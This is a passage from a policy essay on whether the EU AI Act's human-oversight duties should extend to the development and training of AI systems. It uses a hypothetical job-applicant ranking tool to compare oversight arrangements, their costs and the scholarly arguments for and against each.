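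The same point applies more strongly to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that Article 14 presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that if people can't oversee an agent effectively just by reacting to what it does, the legal requirement of effective oversight would oblige its provider to design for anticipating its actions as well.

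This fits the wider reading of Article 14, under which the provider must build a system that people can oversee but may choose how to do so. An authority that adopted this reading could use existing law to fault the firm for hiding 270 applicants. The argument therefore shows that oversight constrains development, but not that somebody has to watch the training.

### Harm depends on where people use the system

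A model harms nobody while it sits on the firm's servers, and how much harm it does later depends on how people use it. Suppose a model ranks job applicants lower for employment gaps. At a small shop that interviews all ten applicants and uses the ranking only to decide who comes in first, an applicant with a gap gets a later interview. At a chain that interviews only the top five of 300, the same applicant could miss out on the job. Someone overseeing training might worry about the first case and miss the second.

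Green's account of when governments should use algorithms also depends on context, specifically on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much individual discretion the decision requires. An agency might hand over a routine prediction to a trustworthy algorithm, but it should leave a decision that requires a lot of discretion mainly to people, however good the algorithm is. Inspecting training data can't show how much discretion a decision requires.

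For a hiring tool, though, much of the context is known in advance. The firm has to state an intended purpose and consider foreseeable misuse, so its overseer can assume that employers will use the ranking to decide whom to interview. The overseer doesn't need to know which supermarket will buy the tool to see that 40 invited applicants over 55 are too few. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose model, whose maker can't examine the data for every hiring, lending or medical tool that somebody may later build on it. The objection supports keeping oversight in use, but it doesn't justify leaving the data of a single-purpose tool unsupervised.

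### Would a new duty repeat old ones?

Articles 9, 10 and 17 already cover risks, data and quality management, and some critics think the Act demands too much as it is. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed the deadlines, but in Raposo's view the main problems lie in the Act's design. Standards are unfinished and have to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing. Providers face overlapping assessments under several laws, and there are too few notified bodies, the organisations that carry out third-party assessments.

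Raposo also argues that rules so complex that authorities apply them inconsistently don't protect rights better, because complexity favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time. Raposo doesn't discuss supervising development, but anyone who accepts this criticism should be reluctant to add another article with its own records and guidelines.

However, two rules can cover the same subject but serve different purposes. Machinery was removed from the Act's high-risk rules, ostensibly to avoid duplication, but Ståhl and Romani object that the Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork and that the change left a gap.

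A new duty to examine data for bias would repeat Article 10, but a duty to give somebody authority over training would add something, because none of the three articles clearly imposes one. A single sentence in the standard for Article 17, requiring that whoever is accountable for the data can also delay training, would achieve most of this. The duplication argument therefore counts heavily against a second Article 14 but only slightly against a sentence like that.

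### What it would cost small firms and researchers

A useful check of the ranking tool is affordable. Reading a random sample and every application from people over 55, then having recruiters relabel 300 applications, would take about 38 hours. At €30 an hour, that costs about €1,100. A day of a senior manager's time at €60 an hour brings the total to roughly €1,600.

Suppose discovering the gap penalty after release would cost the firm €50,000 in refunds, legal advice and retraining. The check would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a fault by about three percentage points. This calculation leaves out the applicants' losses, so the check is worth more to society than to the firm.

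For a small firm, finding an independent overseer is harder than finding the hours for oversight. In a company of eight people, the person who understands the data probably also built the model and talks to the customers, so appointing that person as overseer would change little. The firm could ask a board member or somebody from another small company to approve the data, but either would need time to understand it.

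An extended duty would also be hard to apply to research. It could keep the Act's exclusion for projects that never lead to a release, but a developer often doesn't know which of, say, 50 experimental models will become the product. If the law required approval before training, the firm would have to approve all 50 or retrain the chosen one. It makes more sense to let engineers experiment until the firm decides to build a product, and then require approval of the data and the target.

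### Would it weaken the employer's responsibility?

If the firm had its own official overseer, the chain might rely on that person. A recruiter who knows that a qualified person approved the training data has more reason to trust the ranking. Green finds that human oversight policies give a false sense of security about flawed algorithms, and approval of the data could have the same effect on employers.

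In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act should guarantee independent human review and keep employers responsible for software they buy. They also want collective bargaining to cover a system's design and introduction, because workers who hear about it shortly before installation have no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains.

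Bargaining over design can give people outside the data team influence over development, but it would do little for job applicants, who don't work for the chain and have no union there. Their protection depends on the chain remaining responsible for its decisions to reject applicants.

The risk of blurring comes mostly from using one name for two jobs. Sterz and colleagues exclude engineering decisions from their definition of human oversight, and Green uses the term only for human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. A law could follow them by calling the firm's duty "supervision of development" and stating that it leaves Article 26 unchanged. Contracts can also help. Punzi and colleagues list questions to ask about recruitment systems, including who is responsible for oversight, such as the developer or the recruiter, and at which stages of the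 system's pipeline it takes place. If the firm and the chain had to answer both questions in writing, neither could easily claim later that the other was in charge.

The objection is a good one against stretching the term "human oversight". It has little force against a separate duty.

### Should anyone use the tool at all?

Oversight in use and supervision of development both come after the decision to use an algorithm. Green thinks governments should have to defend that decision first, and proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages.

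In the first stage, an agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. It has to show that the use doesn't cross a red line, that the decision suits an algorithm, and that the algorithm is trustworthy. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that they can do so effectively. Developers would run experiments first with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the tool. In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report and must give approval before the agency can adopt the algorithm. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

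If a city council wanted to use the ranking tool, this process could catch an invalid measure of suitability that other checks tend to accept. Green counts an algorithm as trustworthy only if the outcome it predicts can be measured validly. The council's personnel department would have to explain why a past recruiter's invitation to interview is a good measure of suitability, which it couldn't do by cleaning up the labels. A sceptical councillor could ask about it in public.

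Green's proposal covers governments, and a private company such as a supermarket chain has no obvious equivalent of a city council. The proposal also doesn't give anyone power over a training run, although the need for later approval would put pressure on the developer during development.

Laux starts from the same doubts about human overseers and develops a set of safeguards called "institutionalised distrust". The idea, taken from democratic theory, is that voters can trust a government more when elections, courts and limited terms guard against officials abusing their power. Laux applies this to AI oversight through six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability through courts and appeals, and transparency. They apply mainly to public institutions, but Laux thinks they can be relevant to private companies.

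They are useful for designing checks on development because the firm's approver is as fallible as the chain's recruiter. An auditor who depends on the firm for repeat business may be too lenient, so Laux suggests rotating auditors, while conceding that newcomers may be less competent. A group is harder to corrupt than one person, but if the aim is also to make better judgments, Laux thinks two people are almost always too few and would add a third. Laux warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about values. For example, an approver can show that the tool invites older applicants at four fifths of the rate for younger ones, but can't prove that this ratio is fair.

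### Four options for the ranking tool

The table compares four arrangements for the same tool, assuming that the high-risk duties already apply.

| Arrangement | Who acts | What they can stop | Faults they could catch | Main cost | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present division | Recruiters and analysts at the chain; the firm's own staff before release | A single ranking, or use of the tool at the chain | Misread applications; bias across groups after many cases | Recruiters' reading time | How well trained recruiters perform under Articles 14 and 26 |
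| Present division with stricter enforcement of data duties | Market surveillance authority | Further sale or use of a non-compliant tool | Gap penalty and shortage of older applicants, if inspectors look for them | Public inspectors; the firm's time | How often authorities will inspect, and whether firms respond |
| Named approver for data, training and release | A senior person at the firm | Use of a data set, a training run or the release | Gap penalty, shortage of older applicants and a poor target | About €1,600 for each full check, plus delays | Whether approvers refuse when they should |
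| Independent review before release | Outside experts | The release | The same faults, and those that the firm prefers to overlook | Fees and waiting time | Whether outsiders find more than the firm's own staff |

Under the present division, the firm may well find the gap penalty on its own, because Article 10 requires it to look for bias. If it doesn't, the chain has to find it from the results, after the tool has turned people away. The other three arrangements would keep oversight during use, because without it none of them would reliably catch a misread forklift licence or an employer who uses the tool for the wrong vacancies.

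Stricter enforcement needs no new law, and even rare inspections could change what firms do. Suppose a country has 200 hiring tools and its authority inspects ten a year, so that each firm has a 5% chance of an inspection. If careless labelling led to a fine of €500,000, the expected cost would be €25,000 a year, far more than the €1,600 check. This assumes that inspectors would find the fault, that the firm takes the threat seriously and that the country has set up its authority. Caroli argued in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, written when the Omnibus was still a proposal, that member states' delays in setting up enforcement were an even bigger problem than the missing standards, because companies can comply without standards but nobody can enforce the Act without authorities.

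A named approver would act earliest. Acting early matters most for the shortage of older applicants, because finding more of them could take months, and less for the labels, because the firm can quickly retrain this tool if somebody discovers the gap penalty after training. Power over the data and the release is therefore much more useful for this tool than power to interrupt training. The reverse could be true for a language model that takes months to train.

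Independent reviewers have no launch date to meet, which is their main advantage over the firm's own approver, but they are the slowest and most expensive choice. Notified bodies are already scarce, as Raposo points out, and sending every hiring tool to them would lengthen the queue for medical devices. Because of the Act's conditions on sensitive data, independent reviewers might also have to rely on the firm's own figures for disability or ethnic origin.

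For the ranking tool, a named approver combined with occasional inspections looks like the best value. The approver makes it more likely that somebody examines the data in time, and the prospect of an inspection gives the firm a reason to listen to the approver. Independent review is easier to justify where a fault could kill someone, or where the provider is so small that none of its staff are independent of the product.

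This ranking depends on the untested assumption that approvers would refuse bad data. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by giving 40 data teams the same 50,000 invented applications with a planted gap penalty, assigning half of the teams an approver who can delay training, and counting how many teams in each group train on the faulty labels. If 80% of teams without an approver did so and 40% of teams with one did, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
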